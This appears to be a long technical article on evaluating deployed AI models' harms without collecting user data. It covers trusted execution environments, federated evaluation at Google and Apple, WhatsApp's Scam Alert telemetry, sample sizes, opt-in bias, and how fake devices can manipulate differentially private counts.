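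Chip makers don't promise to stop this kind of attack. When researchers reported an earlier one that required access to the motherboard, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack was outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker is independent of Google and doesn't collude with it. A maker that signed a false attestation, voluntarily or under government pressure, could defeat the system without any of these exploits.

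None of these researchers attacked Recorder's servers. An outside attacker would first need deep control of a Google server and, in some cases, access to the building. But Google already has both, and the system is supposed to protect users from Google as well. The hardware makes it much harder for an employee to snoop casually, and the public log makes it easier to discover if Google secretly changes what the system is used for. The system offers weaker protection if a company is determined to attack its own machines or a government compels it to.

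An operator might also learn something without breaking the encryption. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data, program timing and memory access patterns. In response to a 2026 study of such leaks, AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) advised developers to avoid accessing memory in ways that depend on secret data. This is difficult with a language model, which has to look up each piece of the user's text in a table. Differential privacy doesn't help, because the leak happens before the program adds noise. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more side channels, which is one of their reasons for adding cryptography.

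SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a weakness in attestation that lets an attacker divert a connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine. The weakness affects Meta's system for WhatsApp, among others. The same attack may not work against Google's system, because its phones encrypt each upload using a key that the attested service has signed, instead of relying only on a secure connection.

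Publishing the code helps only if someone finds the flaws in it. Andrew Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reviews recent failures at smaller companies that run AI models in TEEs. At Phala, attackers breached a server that was running in a developer bypass mode. At Venice, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw that could let an insider read the model's answers. Google's system has a different design and far more engineers behind it, but outsiders who want to verify its claims face the same kind of work.

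### No case to open

Suppose Google did rate Recorder's summaries and found that 300 in a batch had reversed the meaning of a doctor's instructions. Nobody could open one of the 300 to see what went wrong. Lagzdin and Ramage present this restriction as a guarantee that no human can access data from an individual device. Google's engineers also wouldn't know whom to warn.

Engineers could ask Gemma narrower questions, such as whether the errors involved negations, numbers or names, or whether they occurred mostly in long recordings. Each new histogram uses up more of the privacy budget, and finer categories contain fewer cases. With 300 cases and noise of a few people per category, a few such questions would still be informative. The engineers could then create artificial recordings with the same features and try to reproduce the fault in the laboratory.

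The harder problem is that nobody can check whether the 300 were errors, because the TEE is designed to stop people from reading real outputs. Google could test the judge on recordings from volunteers, but they might speak differently from other users and talk about different things.

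## How can a model be evaluated on users' data without collecting it?

A company can use federated evaluation, in which it sends the test to users' phones. The phones measure the model's performance on data they already hold and send back only scores.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new summarization model drops the word "not" less often than the current one. It sends the new model and a test program to a group of phones. While each phone charges overnight, the model summarizes some recent messages and the program scores the results. The phone sends back a score, such as "20 summaries, one error", but not the messages or summaries. The server combines the scores from thousands of phones, ideally with secure aggregation or in a trusted execution environment so that nobody sees any individual phone's score.

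Scores need this protection because the company writes the test and could write one that reveals something about the user instead of the model, such as whether their messages mention a pregnancy.

### Google's keyboard and Apple's news rankings

Google evaluated a smartphone keyboard's next-word predictions without collecting what users typed. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the predictions improved when the model learned from the phone owner's typing. The researchers couldn't test this on a server because the typing stayed on the phones.

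Each phone set aside the newest 20 percent of its stored text and measured the shared model's accuracy on it. The phone then trained a personal copy of the model on the older 80 percent, tested the copy on the same newer text and sent back the change in accuracy. More than 300,000 phones sent results. With the best training settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6 to 19 percent, and 47 percent of users gained at least 2 percentage points. Another combination of settings lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points. The experiment didn't change the predictions users saw.

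The server also built a histogram of the changes, which showed how many users a personal model made worse off. This count is more useful than the average for detecting harm, because a model can improve for most people and fail badly for a few. The researchers also proposed a gate that would let a phone reject a personal model that did worse on the phone's own data. This could protect the user even if the developer never heard about the failure.

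*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general system that Apple built. Phones download a list of available tasks, pick one at random and run it only when they are plugged in, idle and on an unmetered network. They keep a limited sample of recent interactions to test on. Only users who have opted in take part, and they can inspect what their phone sent. Apple strips identifiers such as IP addresses but stores each phone's scores as a separate record, which protects users less than if Apple could see only the total across phones. The team accepted this risk because the scores contain little information.

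Apple used the system to tune an algorithm that ranks news articles on the phone. In one run, the tuned settings cut the prediction error on stored data by 86 percent, and in a live test they raised daily article views by 1.98 percent. Another run cut the error by only 23 percent but raised views almost as much, by 1.87 percent. The two runs defined a correct prediction differently, so the error figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a large gain on stored data doesn't guarantee a large gain for users, and the same could be true of a safety score.

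### Where the correct answers come from

To score an output, the phone needs the right output to compare it with. This is easy to get for a keyboard, because the user types the next word anyway. Similarly, a phone that suggests apps can check which app the user opened.

User corrections are less reliable. Paulik and colleagues warn that if a phone tested dictation only on transcripts that users had edited, the test data would consist mostly of errors that users had caught. User ratings depend on people's willingness to give them, and different people apply different standards.

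For speech recognition, Apple used a model that estimates how likely each transcribed word is to be correct. Averaging these estimates gives an approximate error rate without a correct transcript:

estimated word error rate = 100 × (1 − average confidence) + a correction for words the recognizer left out

On 3,654 requests that people had transcribed, the estimate was 12.1 percent and the true rate was 12.0 percent. On users' phones, the estimate was 14.4 percent with 10,000 requests, 13.2 percent with 100,000 and 13.1 percent with 300,000. Paulik and colleagues traced the remaining gap of about one percentage point to their own test set, from which Apple had removed recordings that contained only background noise. Real users often make such recordings, so the federated test exposed a difference between the laboratory data and real use.

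But this error affected about one word in eight, and the estimate still took roughly 100,000 requests to stabilize. An estimate with an unexplained gap of one percentage point would be useless for a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 outputs.

Open-ended text is harder to score than speech because the phone can't compare the output with one right answer. Many summaries of the same message can be correct, for example. User actions, such as opening the original message, are only a rough guide to whether the summary was good. The consequences of bad medical advice may appear days later and never be recorded on the phone.

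The remaining option is a judging model, but its errors can easily outnumber the harms it is meant to detect. The judge must also be small enough to run on the phone if the text is to stay there. Cheu and colleagues moved the judging to a server for Recorder because smaller models limit label quality and can slow the phone down.

Some safety research on language models covers federated training, in which phones or organizations improve a shared model without pooling their data. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) found that harmful responses in participants' training data made the shared model significantly less safe, and that filtering them out improved safety. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tested a defense that identifies and excludes malicious participants, in a setting where they made up 30 percent of the total. These methods could prevent some harmful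 behavior, but a developer would still need a way to evaluate the finished model while people are using it.

### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging app, now evaluates a deployed safety feature, Scam Alert, without collecting messages. The feature is an optional model that runs on the phone and checks messages from people outside the user's contacts. Meta trained it on scam conversations that users had reported, and published a detailed account of the design in August 2026.

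When the model flags a message, WhatsApp pauses the chat and shows a warning that the sender can't see. The user can block and report the sender or mark the chat as trusted. The phone has no correct answers to check the model against, so these choices are used instead. Blocking the sender probably means the warning was right, and trusting the chat probably means it was a false alarm.

The phone records only how many warnings appeared and which action the user took. At random times when idle, it requests a list of measurement tasks from WhatsApp and rejects any whose privacy settings don't meet limits built into the app. It then turns its records into totals, such as warnings per day, encrypts them and sends them through an outside relay that removes the phone's IP address. An anonymous credential proves that the data comes from a real copy of WhatsApp without identifying which one. A TEE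 adds the phone's counts to running totals and discards the originals. Before WhatsApp sees the results, the TEE removes those from groups that are too small and adds noise. If an attacker broke into the TEE, they would find counts of warnings but no messages.

Meta also uses these counts to compare new versions of the model. The phone downloads a list of available versions and uses its own random number to assign itself to a test group, so Meta can't choose which version a particular person gets. A test group can grow but never shrink, so no one can narrow it down to one user.

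Every version of WhatsApp's Scam Alerts model, including experimental ones, goes on a public log before any phone can download it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs a digital fingerprint of each version, and the app won't load a model that doesn't match the log. Researchers can obtain the models and test how they respond to different messages (Pogorelec, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*). Users can also switch on a log that records which version ran on their phone and what it flagged.

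WhatsApp's rollout of Scam Alert is at an early stage. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026) reported in late August that some Android testers could turn the feature on. The public launch followed on 8 December, starting in countries where English is widely spoken, with more languages planned for 2027. Starks (2026), in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*, described the feature as fully rolled out that day. But WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026) said the rollout was gradual and would take weeks to reach some users, and Pogorelec also wrote that it had only begun. The launch reports give no figures for scams caught or false alarms, so it is too early to judge how well the model works.

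### What Scam Alert's counts can show

The counts are most useful for revealing false alarms. If users trusted 20 percent of flagged chats last month and 40 percent this month, the model has probably become worse at distinguishing scams from ordinary messages. The counts measure the share of warnings that users reject. Meta writes that they are essential for measuring the false-positive rate, but to calculate that rate, it would also need to know how many harmless messages the model had checked.

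The user's choice can be wrong too. A user fooled by a scammer will mark the chat as trusted, and the phone will count a correct warning as a false alarm. Scam Alert will then never flag that chat again. People may also block a legitimate business because its messages are annoying.

Neither count includes missed scams, so a fall in correct warnings could mean that the model had become worse or that scammers had sent fewer messages.

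Test groups partly solve this problem. Because phones join at random, large groups should receive scams at about the same rate. Imagine two groups of 100,000 phones in the same week:

| Model version | Warnings | User blocked and reported | User trusted the chat | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| New A | 400 | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| New B | 250 | 150 | 75 | 25 |

Version A appears to catch as many scams as the old version with fewer false alarms. Version B probably misses about half the scams that the old version catches, even though users reject the same share of its warnings. The counts can show that one version misses more scams than another, but not how many scams both miss. If no version recognizes a new kind of investment fraud, the counts will look normal in every group.

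Outsiders could fill part of this gap by running known scams through the published model and measuring how many it misses. That test would not include new frauds either.

WhatsApp can also get the text of messages when users choose to send it. Users can report a scam, including one that the model missed. If they think the model raised a false alarm, they can mark the chat as trusted and then choose to share the last five messages they received in it. The messages help engineers see what confused the model, such as a real delivery company asking for a customs fee. Engineers still have to check that the messages are harmless, because a scammer will have convinced some of the users who share them. As with Apple's report button, the sender hasn't agreed to share the messages.

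Other scam detectors may send back even less data. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind and GovTech Singapore project that uses small Gemma models on the phone to detect scams in private chats, with no data going to the cloud. If the phones don't send counts either, the developers can't compare versions in the field as Meta can.

### Does Scam Alert report automatically?

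Meta promises "no automatic reporting" and writes that message content, "or even the fact a scam was detected", reaches its servers only if the user chooses to report it. But phones with Scam Alert send daily counts of warnings without asking the user each time. A count of 1 for Tuesday shows that the model detected a likely scam that day.

The promise fits the design only if the TEE doesn't count as one of Meta's servers. That reading is reasonable because the TEE is supposed to keep Meta out and WhatsApp receives only noisy totals. On this reading, Meta is promising that it can't learn whether any particular person received a warning. This is valuable, but it is narrower than the wording suggests and depends on the hardware. Meta's post describes a switch for turning off Scam Alert entirely, but not one for turning off only the counts. Meta plans to let users review what their phone has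 sent and the value of ε that applied.

### How many phones a comparison needs

A company comparing two versions has to decide how many phones should try each one. Suppose the old version produces a harmful output on 0.10 percent of phones in a week and the new one does so on 0.15 percent. The company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large (the test's power). It also accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe (the significance level). The number of phones needed in each group is roughly:

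*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. The formula gives about 78,000 phones per group. On average, 78 phones in the old group and 118 in the new one would have a harmful output. The difference between the groups typically varies by about 14 by chance, so a gap of 40 is usually large enough to detect.

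These figures assume that phones detect every harm perfectly and that the company sees exact counts. Other conditions require more phones:

| What the company receives | Phones per group |
|---|---|
| Exact counts | 78,000 |
| Totals with noise added once, at ε = 1 | 80,000 |
| Exact counts from a classifier that catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases | 870,000 |
| Answers with noise added on each phone, at ε = 1 | 58 million |

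Because the classifier is imperfect, the test has to be 11 times larger, and the classifier's error rates have to be the same on both versions. If its false-positive rate rose from 1.00 percent on the old version to 1.05 percent on the new one, that would add about as many flags as the real difference in harm.

Rarer harms require many more phones. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1.5 in 100,000 takes nearly 8 million phones per group, even with exact counts. If the company wants a separate answer for each language, it needs that many speakers of each language. And if it runs 20 comparisons at the 5 percent level, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

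### Who tries the new version first?

A live test detects an unsafe model by exposing some users to its harmful outputs. In the example with 78,000 phones per group, about 40 more people receive a harmful output than if everyone had kept the old version. Skipping the test could do far more harm. If the company released the same version to 140 million phones, about 70,000 more people would be affected every week, and without a comparison group the company might not notice.

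This is a good argument for starting small, but it doesn't show that the people in the test agreed to take part. Users choose to turn on Scam Alert, but their phones are randomly selected to get an experimental model. They can look up which version they had afterwards if they have switched on the log. This may be acceptable for a scam detector that has already passed laboratory tests, since users can still ignore a false alarm or spot a scam themselves. A company testing a model that summarizes doctors' letters should ask for explicit consent.

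A responsible live test also needs a rule for stopping early, and privacy protections can delay the stop. Meta limits how often the TEE releases results, so a serious fault could continue until the next release. Meta also can't shrink test groups, which prevents it from targeting one person but also from limiting a worrying experiment to a few users while it investigates. Presumably it can still end the experiment.

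A company can avoid exposing users to bad outputs by running the new version of a model beside the old one. The phone gives both models the same input, shows the user only the old model's output and scores both. Paulik and colleagues similarly tested candidates on stored interactions to pick the most promising ones before trying them on users in live experiments.

Silent tests can also need fewer phones because each phone tries both versions. In the example, about 16,000 phones are enough if the new version fails on every phone where the old one fails and on another 0.05 percent of phones. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 78,000.

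But users can't react to outputs they never see, so a silent test can't use corrections or blocked senders as correct answers and has to rely on a judge. It also works poorly for long conversations, because the user's next message responds to the old model. A silent test would therefore miss a chatbot that feeds someone's delusions over several weeks. Similarly, once a new model running as an agent chooses a different action from the old one, the phone can't show it what would have happened next without carrying out that action.

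Running two models uses more battery and memory, and the second run does nothing for the user at that moment. So Apple's opt-in is a sensible minimum even when the data stays on the phone. Paulik and colleagues note that the paper on Google's system for training models across phones doesn't describe a similar mechanism.

Withholding a new model's warnings during a silent test can harm users. If an experimental scam detector flags a message that the current one has passed, that is some evidence that the user is about to lose money. But showing the warning would end the silent test for that user, and an unproven model may produce mostly false alarms. The company should decide before the test how confident the new model must be for the phone to warn the user anyway.

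## Which users and harms are missing from the data?

Even a perfect count of harmful outputs covers only the phones that send something. The share and kinds of users, devices and harms that a method can observe make up its coverage. If the people who take part differ from everyone else, the measured rate is wrong by:

error = share not taking part × (rate among participants − rate among the others)

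Suppose 20 percent of users opt in to sending data, and 0.05 percent of them receive a harmful output each week. Among the other 80 percent, the rate is 0.20 percent, perhaps because more of them have old phones or speak languages that the model handles badly. The rate across all users is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17 percent, but the company's dashboard shows 0.05 percent. The company can't calculate this 0.12 percentage point error because it doesn't know the rate among users who send nothing.

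### Why more participants don't help

If the feature has 10 million users and 2 million opt in, the dashboard might show a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.047 to 0.053 percent. With 100 million users and the same opt-in rate, the interval would be narrower but still centered on the same wrong estimate.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that explains this:

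error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of whatever the company measures, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and being harmed. The formula is exact as long as the recorded values are correct. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and closer in larger populations, but nothing does so when people choose whether to take part.

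In the example, ρ is only about −0.015, but that is enough to make the estimate from 2 million volunteers about as inaccurate as one from 1,200 randomly chosen phones, of which only two would typically have a harmful output. Meng found an even smaller correlation, about −0.005, in surveys before the 2016 US election, where Trump voters were slightly less likely to be recorded as Trump voters. That correlation made an estimate from 2.3 million responses about as inaccurate as one from 400 random responses.

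*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared two large, unrepresentative surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official figures. One survey, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, an error typical of a random sample of about eight people. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses a week, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 carefully recruited people came close to the official figure.

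### Who opts in

Opt-in rates can be very low. When Mozilla asked people using test versions of its Firefox browser to share performance data, fewer than 3 percent agreed. Home Assistant, a smart-home system, has a higher rate. Its statistics page showed 661,006 active installations, which it estimates are less than a fourth of the total. It has to estimate the total because installations that don't opt in send no analytics.

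The way a project asks for data also affects who answers. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux computers, asked users to install and run a small data-collection program. According to *Opt-in Telemetry and Asking Users for Feedback May Not Work in Practice* (2023), 55 percent of the 2,516 responses came from people using Fedora, a version of Linux. GNOME warned that the respondents followed its social media channels and were comfortable with a command-line tool, so they didn't represent all its users.

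A low opt-in rate doesn't always produce a large error. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) could check whether its volunteers were typical because nearly every copy of Firefox already sent its start-up time through a separate channel. Start-up times were about 2 percent shorter among the volunteers, well within the margin of error. But people probably don't decide whether to share data based on how fast their browser opens. Harm could be more closely related to that decision, for example if people who discuss their health with a model are more careful about privacy.

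Firefox's telemetry may also have missed many Linux users. In Mozilla's discussion *Rationalising Linux audio backend support* (2016), a manager proposed in July dropping official support for ALSA, one of two Linux sound systems that the browser used. Colleagues asked whether the copies of Firefox packaged by Linux distributions sent telemetry at all, and warned that few people opted in. In August, telemetry from test versions showed ALSA's share at 2 to 3.5 percent, and one developer expected it to be lower among ordinary users.

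Firefox's public release dropped support for the ALSA sound system in March 2017, and Linux users without PulseAudio lost their sound. After many complaints, a developer wrote that the telemetry seemed to have underestimated the number of ALSA users. Some of the affected distributions had disabled telemetry in their Firefox packages. The complaints can't show how large the undercount was, but Mozilla had relied on data that missed many of the people most likely to be affected.

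### Should telemetry be on by default?

Opt-out collection, which is on unless the user turns it off, reaches far more people than opt-in collection. Ubuntu's *A first look at desktop metrics* reported a 67 percent "opt in" rate among people installing Ubuntu, a version of Linux. TechRadar's *Two-thirds of Ubuntu users are happy to give up data* pointed out that sharing was on by default, so the figure means that a third of people declined.

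In 2023, developers of the programming language Go debated whether to collect telemetry by default. Russ Cox, who led the project at Google, first proposed telemetry that would be on by default but collect very little from each computer. About 16,000 reports a week are enough to estimate the share of computers with a given property to within 1 percentage point at 99 percent confidence, even if there are a billion computers. Cox (2023) explained in *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* that if a million computers participated, each would have to report less than once a year. If only 100,000 opted in, each would have to report about every six weeks, which makes opt-in collection more invasive for the people who agree to it.

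DevClass' *Go 1.23 released with telemetry uploaded to Google* quotes an objection that there is "no reason" for programming tools to have any telemetry on by default. Other critics worried that someone could identify a company's records if it was the only user of an unusual configuration. Cox, who designed the telemetry, feared that less careful projects would cite Go to justify their own opt-out systems. Several people told him they would volunteer for Go's telemetry but would turn it off if it were on by default. He changed the design to opt-in, and wrote that he would be happy with 10 percent participation and thrilled with 20.

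Whether a sample of phones is enough to detect a harm depends on the privacy method. Cox's 16,000 reports would contain only one or two cases of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If the server adds noise once, at ε = 1, detecting that harm takes 110,000 phones. That is less than 0.1 percent of the phones with Gemini Nano, so each phone could report very rarely. If each phone adds its own noise, even all the phones with Gemini Nano are too few.

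The objections are also stronger for harm detection than for Go's counts of compiler options, because a harm flag can reveal that someone discussed suicide. In 2017 Mozilla proposed combining opt-out collection with RAPPOR's noisy answers to learn the homepages of randomly selected Firefox users, as BetaNews reported in *Privacy*. That would be a reasonable model for a yes-or-no harm flag where the law allows it, but a company should ask users before collecting their actual conversations.

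Another option is to ask users to choose whether to share telemetry. *"Opt-in" metrics planned for Fedora Workstation 42* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes a setup screen that would ask users to answer yes or no, with neither selected in advance. One critic predicted that most people would click yes without understanding the question. People who upgraded from an older version would never see the screen, so their telemetry would stay off.

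About 100 people enabled Go's opt-in telemetry after the first release in October 2023, and almost none of them used Windows. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that the number grew to about 1,800 a week after the team prompted 5 percent of people using Go in VS Code, a popular code editor. As a result, the sample overrepresented VS Code users.

Even so, the data exposed internal errors that Go's developers had thought almost impossible. Many were real bugs that users probably wouldn't have reported. Similarly, *Metrics in KDE* (Edmundson, 2024) reports that opt-in data disproved a KDE desktop developer's claim that nobody used screens smaller than 1024 × 768. A small, skewed sample can therefore show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

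Edmundson also describes a practical drawback of opt-in systems. KDE's users had agreed to share a short list of facts, and adding another would have meant asking them again, so the list barely grew. A company that discovered a new kind of harm after users had opted in could also have to ask them again before collecting data on it.

### Phones that can't take part

Some people never get to choose, because technical rules exclude their phones:

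| What the system requires | Who is missing | Why their rate of harm might differ |
|---|---|---|
| An internet connection | People who are mostly offline | They can't look up whether an answer is right |
| An idle, charging phone on an unmetered network | People who rely on mobile data or charge only briefly | They may have older phones and less stable connections |
| Enough memory for a judging model | Owners of cheaper phones | Their phones may run smaller models that make more mistakes |
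| Current software | Owners of phones that no longer get updates | They keep faults that the company has fixed elsewhere |
| A supported language | Speakers of other languages | The model may have seen little text in their language |
| An adult's account | Children | They may trust a wrong answer more readily |

Each requirement for data collection has a good reason. Running a test on battery power in the middle of the day would inconvenience the phone's owner, and collecting less data from children protects them. But several requirements can exclude the same person, because the owner of an old, cheap phone may also rely on mobile data and speak an unsupported language.

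Harms can also go undetected on phones that send reports. If the classifier misses harmful responses in Swahili, a Swahili speaker's phone will keep reporting that nothing went wrong. The company will then count that person as covered, which is worse than knowing that the data are missing.

Minimum group sizes exclude some people even after their phones have reported. WhatsApp's system removes groups that are too small, and Recorder's releases an unexpected label only if it applies to about 19 people. If a language had 5,000 participating users and 0.2 percent of them received a harmful output, the ten cases would usually fall below a threshold of 19. If a hundred small languages each had ten cases, a breakdown by language would hide all 1,000. Combining the languages would make the harm visible, but engineers wouldn't know which languages to fix. A dashboard should mark these results as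 missing rather than zero, as it should for devices that send nothing.

Filters on the device can remove unusual cases even earlier. In Fedora's plan, the computer would report only installed software that appears on a list of known packages. This protects someone with a unique program, but nobody learns about problems with that program.

### People who are misusing the model

People who deliberately misuse a model avoid telemetry for the same reason they don't send reports, and they lose almost nothing by turning it off or never turning it on.

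Suppose one user in 10,000 misuses a model. If 20 percent of ordinary users opt in to data collection but only 1 percent of misusers do, misuse will appear in the data at a rate of about one in 200,000, a twentieth of the true rate. The misusers who do appear are likely to be careless or unaware that their phone is collecting data, so their methods may not resemble those of more capable people. Opt-out collection would also cover users who never look at their settings, but anyone who does look can turn it off.

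### What it means to see no harm

Cox argued that some data is almost always better than none. He wrote that if the 10,000 computers you can see all work properly, a problem that affects even 5 percent of all computers is extremely unlikely. His figure is cautious if those computers are a random sample. In that case the rule of three, the 3/*n* limit for clean tests before release, also applies, and it gives a limit of 0.03 percent.

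The limit applies only to the kind of computer in the sample. If the 10,000 computers come from the fifth of users who opt in, they provide no information about the other four-fifths. Without any assumption about those users, the highest possible rate for everyone is 0.2 × 0.03% + 0.8 × 100%, or just over 80 percent. That figure is implausibly high, but lowering it requires an assumption about the people who didn't opt in. In Firefox's case, all 10,000 volunteers could have had working sound while every copy with telemetry disabled was silent.

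The observations also have to be independent. Each person's outputs share a language, a phone model and a set of habits, so 10,000 harmless outputs from 100 phones count as only about 100 observations when a fault depends on those things. The limit for such a fault is 3 percent rather than 0.03 percent.

### Can a company repair the sample?

The easiest remedy is reweighting, which means giving more weight to groups underrepresented among participants. Suppose half of all users speak English, but five-sixths of participants do. Among participants, the rate of harm is 0.04 percent for English speakers and 0.10 percent for everyone else, which averages to the dashboard's 0.05 percent. Weighting the two groups equally raises the estimate to 0.07 percent.

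That estimate is closer to the true 0.17 percent but still far off, because within each group the people who opted in suffer less harm than those who didn't. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the company has measured. The Census Bureau adjusted its vaccine survey for age, sex, race and education, and the result was still 14 percentage points off. Reweighting also can't correct for a group with no participants, and dividing users into finer groups makes it more likely that some will fall below the minimum size.

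Inviting people at random keeps a sample from being limited to readers of the project's blog, but it doesn't control who accepts. The Census Bureau drew its invitations from a national list of addresses, and fewer than one in ten people responded. A company could send reminders or offer payment to some people who ignored the first invitation, then check whether late responders received harmful outputs more often than early ones. If they did, people who never responded might receive them more often still.

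A paid panel costs more but can provide much better evidence. The accurate vaccine panel recruited people by address and gave tablets and internet access to those who had neither. A company could do something similar with phones, and pay members to let trained reviewers read some of their conversations. Reviewers could find harms that no classifier recognizes. But at a true rate of 0.17 percent, a panel of 1,000 would average fewer than two harmful outputs a week, with an 18 percent chance of none in a given week. People may also avoid sensitive subjects when they know someone will read what they write, and anyone misusing the model would presumably decline to join.

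Panels are therefore most useful for checking a larger system. If the company recruited people with telemetry off as well as on, it could directly estimate the difference in the bias formula. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing rates of 0.05 and 0.20 percent, it would need about 8,700 people in each group, assuming every harm is detected. That is expensive, but realistic for a company the size of Apple or Google.

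It would be easier to collect a single fact from everyone, as Mozilla did with start-up times. Mozilla later planned to check whether telemetry was enabled in a sample of all Firefox browsers, including those whose users had turned it off. The measurement contained no client identifier. The blog post *Mozilla is still screwing around with privacy in Firefox* objected that the server would still see each user's internet address, and that users who had turned telemetry off had already refused data collection.

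## How easily can the results be manipulated?

Missing or false reports from phones can bias a count of harms. A rival company might want a model to look dangerous, while someone who sells a way around the model's safeguards would want to hide it from the developer. Angry customers can coordinate their complaints, and the developer may prefer measures that make its model look safe.

Scammers have a direct motive to distort the counts from WhatsApp's Scam Alert, because Meta uses them to judge whether warnings are accurate. Suppose a new version of the model raised 400 warnings in a test group and users rejected 60 of them, or 15 percent. If scammers staged another 200 flagged chats between their own accounts and marked each one as trusted, the rejection rate would rise to 43 percent, and Meta might withdraw a version that was catching them. Because phones assign themselves to test groups,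 a scammer with a modified app could choose which group to distort.

### What one fake answer is worth

Noise added on each phone makes lies more powerful. With randomized response, the company estimates the rate of harm as (*Y* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1), where *Y* is the share of "yes" answers and *p* is the chance that a phone answers truthfully. Setting *Y* to 1 or 0 shows how many harmed people a single answer adds to the estimate:

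a "yes" adds *p* ÷ (2*p* − 1) = e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1)

a "no" adds −(1 − *p*) ÷ (2*p* − 1) = −1 ÷ (e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1, each "yes" adds 1.58 to the estimated number of harmed users and each "no" subtracts 0.58. When phones follow the protocol, each harmed user adds 1 on average and everyone else adds 0. A fake phone skips the random step, so it can add 1.58 by always sending "yes" or subtract 0.58 by always sending "no".

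If 1 percent of the participating devices are fake, they can therefore add about 1.6 percentage points to the estimated rate of harm, or hide a real rate of about 0.6 percent. Their influence grows quickly as ε falls:

| ε | A fake "yes" counts as | A fake "no" counts as | Harm rate that 1% fake devices can invent | Real harm rate that they can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 people | −9.5 people | 10.5% | 9.6% |
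| 0.5 | 2.5 people | −1.5 people | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.58 people | −0.58 people | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.16 people | −0.16 people | 1.2% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 1.02 people | −0.02 people | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| No noise on the phone | 1 person | 0 people | 1.0% | None |

If phones don't add noise to their reports, fake devices can still inflate the measured rate of harm, but they can barely lower it. A false "no" adds zero to the total, so if 1 percent of devices were fake and all reported "no", a true rate of 0.6 percent would be measured as 0.594 percent.

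*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes randomized response as robust because each phone can change the raw sum by at most 1. But the company then has to correct the sum for the noise, which magnifies that change. In the paper's example, phones give the wrong answer 49 percent of the time, so switching one answer from "no" to "yes" raises the corrected estimate by 50 people.

An attacker who only wants to cause a false alarm needs far fewer than 1 percent of devices. Among a million phones at ε = 1, about 1,800 fake "yes" answers would produce a false signal of three standard errors. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) cites black-market prices of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, which are now old, 1,800 accounts would cost between $54 and $900.

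### Why better statistics can't remove the lies

The company might hope to find a cleverer estimator that ignores the fakes. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that for a yes-or-no question this is impossible with any locally private method in which each phone sends its answer without further exchanges. If an attacker controls *m* of *n* phones, the worst-case error is at least on the order of:

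1 ÷ (ε√*n*) + *m* ÷ (ε*n*)

The first term is the ordinary random error, and the second comes from the attack. In the proof, the attacker simply picks *m* phones at random and has them all say "yes". The answers then look so much like those of an honest population with a higher rate of harm that no analysis can reliably tell the two apart. Privacy causes this problem because each message must be almost independent of the truth, so the company has to react strongly to small changes in the messages, including changes made by an attacker.

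Manipulation gets easier as the list of possible answers grows. With *d* categories, Cheu, Smith and Ullman show that an attacker who controls *m* of *n* phones can shift the whole histogram by about *m*√*d* ÷ (ε*n*), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Fake users who lied about their data but added noise honestly could shift it by only about *m* ÷ *n*. The estimates become useless once the share of fake phones reaches roughly ε ÷ √*d*, which is about 1 percent for a search over 10,000 possible words at ε = 1.

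Some methods resist manipulation better than others with similar accuracy. Suppose phones report one of 15 options (14 categories of harm and "none") at ε = 1. By the formulas of Cao and colleagues, each fake phone counts as about 9.1 people under the standard extension of randomized response. Under optimized unary encoding, where phones send a separate noisy yes or no for every category, each fake phone counts as about 3.2 people in the category it targets. A company that expects attacks should probably choose optimized unary encoding, even if the other method is simpler.

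Cao and colleagues also tested a method for finding the most common items, which a company could use to discover new kinds of failure. In synthetic data, San Francisco fire alarm records and US census data, fake users making up 5 percent of the total pushed ten randomly chosen, unpopular items into the top 15. The attack worked almost entirely because the fake users skipped the noise the protocol requires. When they followed the protocol and lied only about their data, they could not promote a single item, even when they made up 10 percent of all users.

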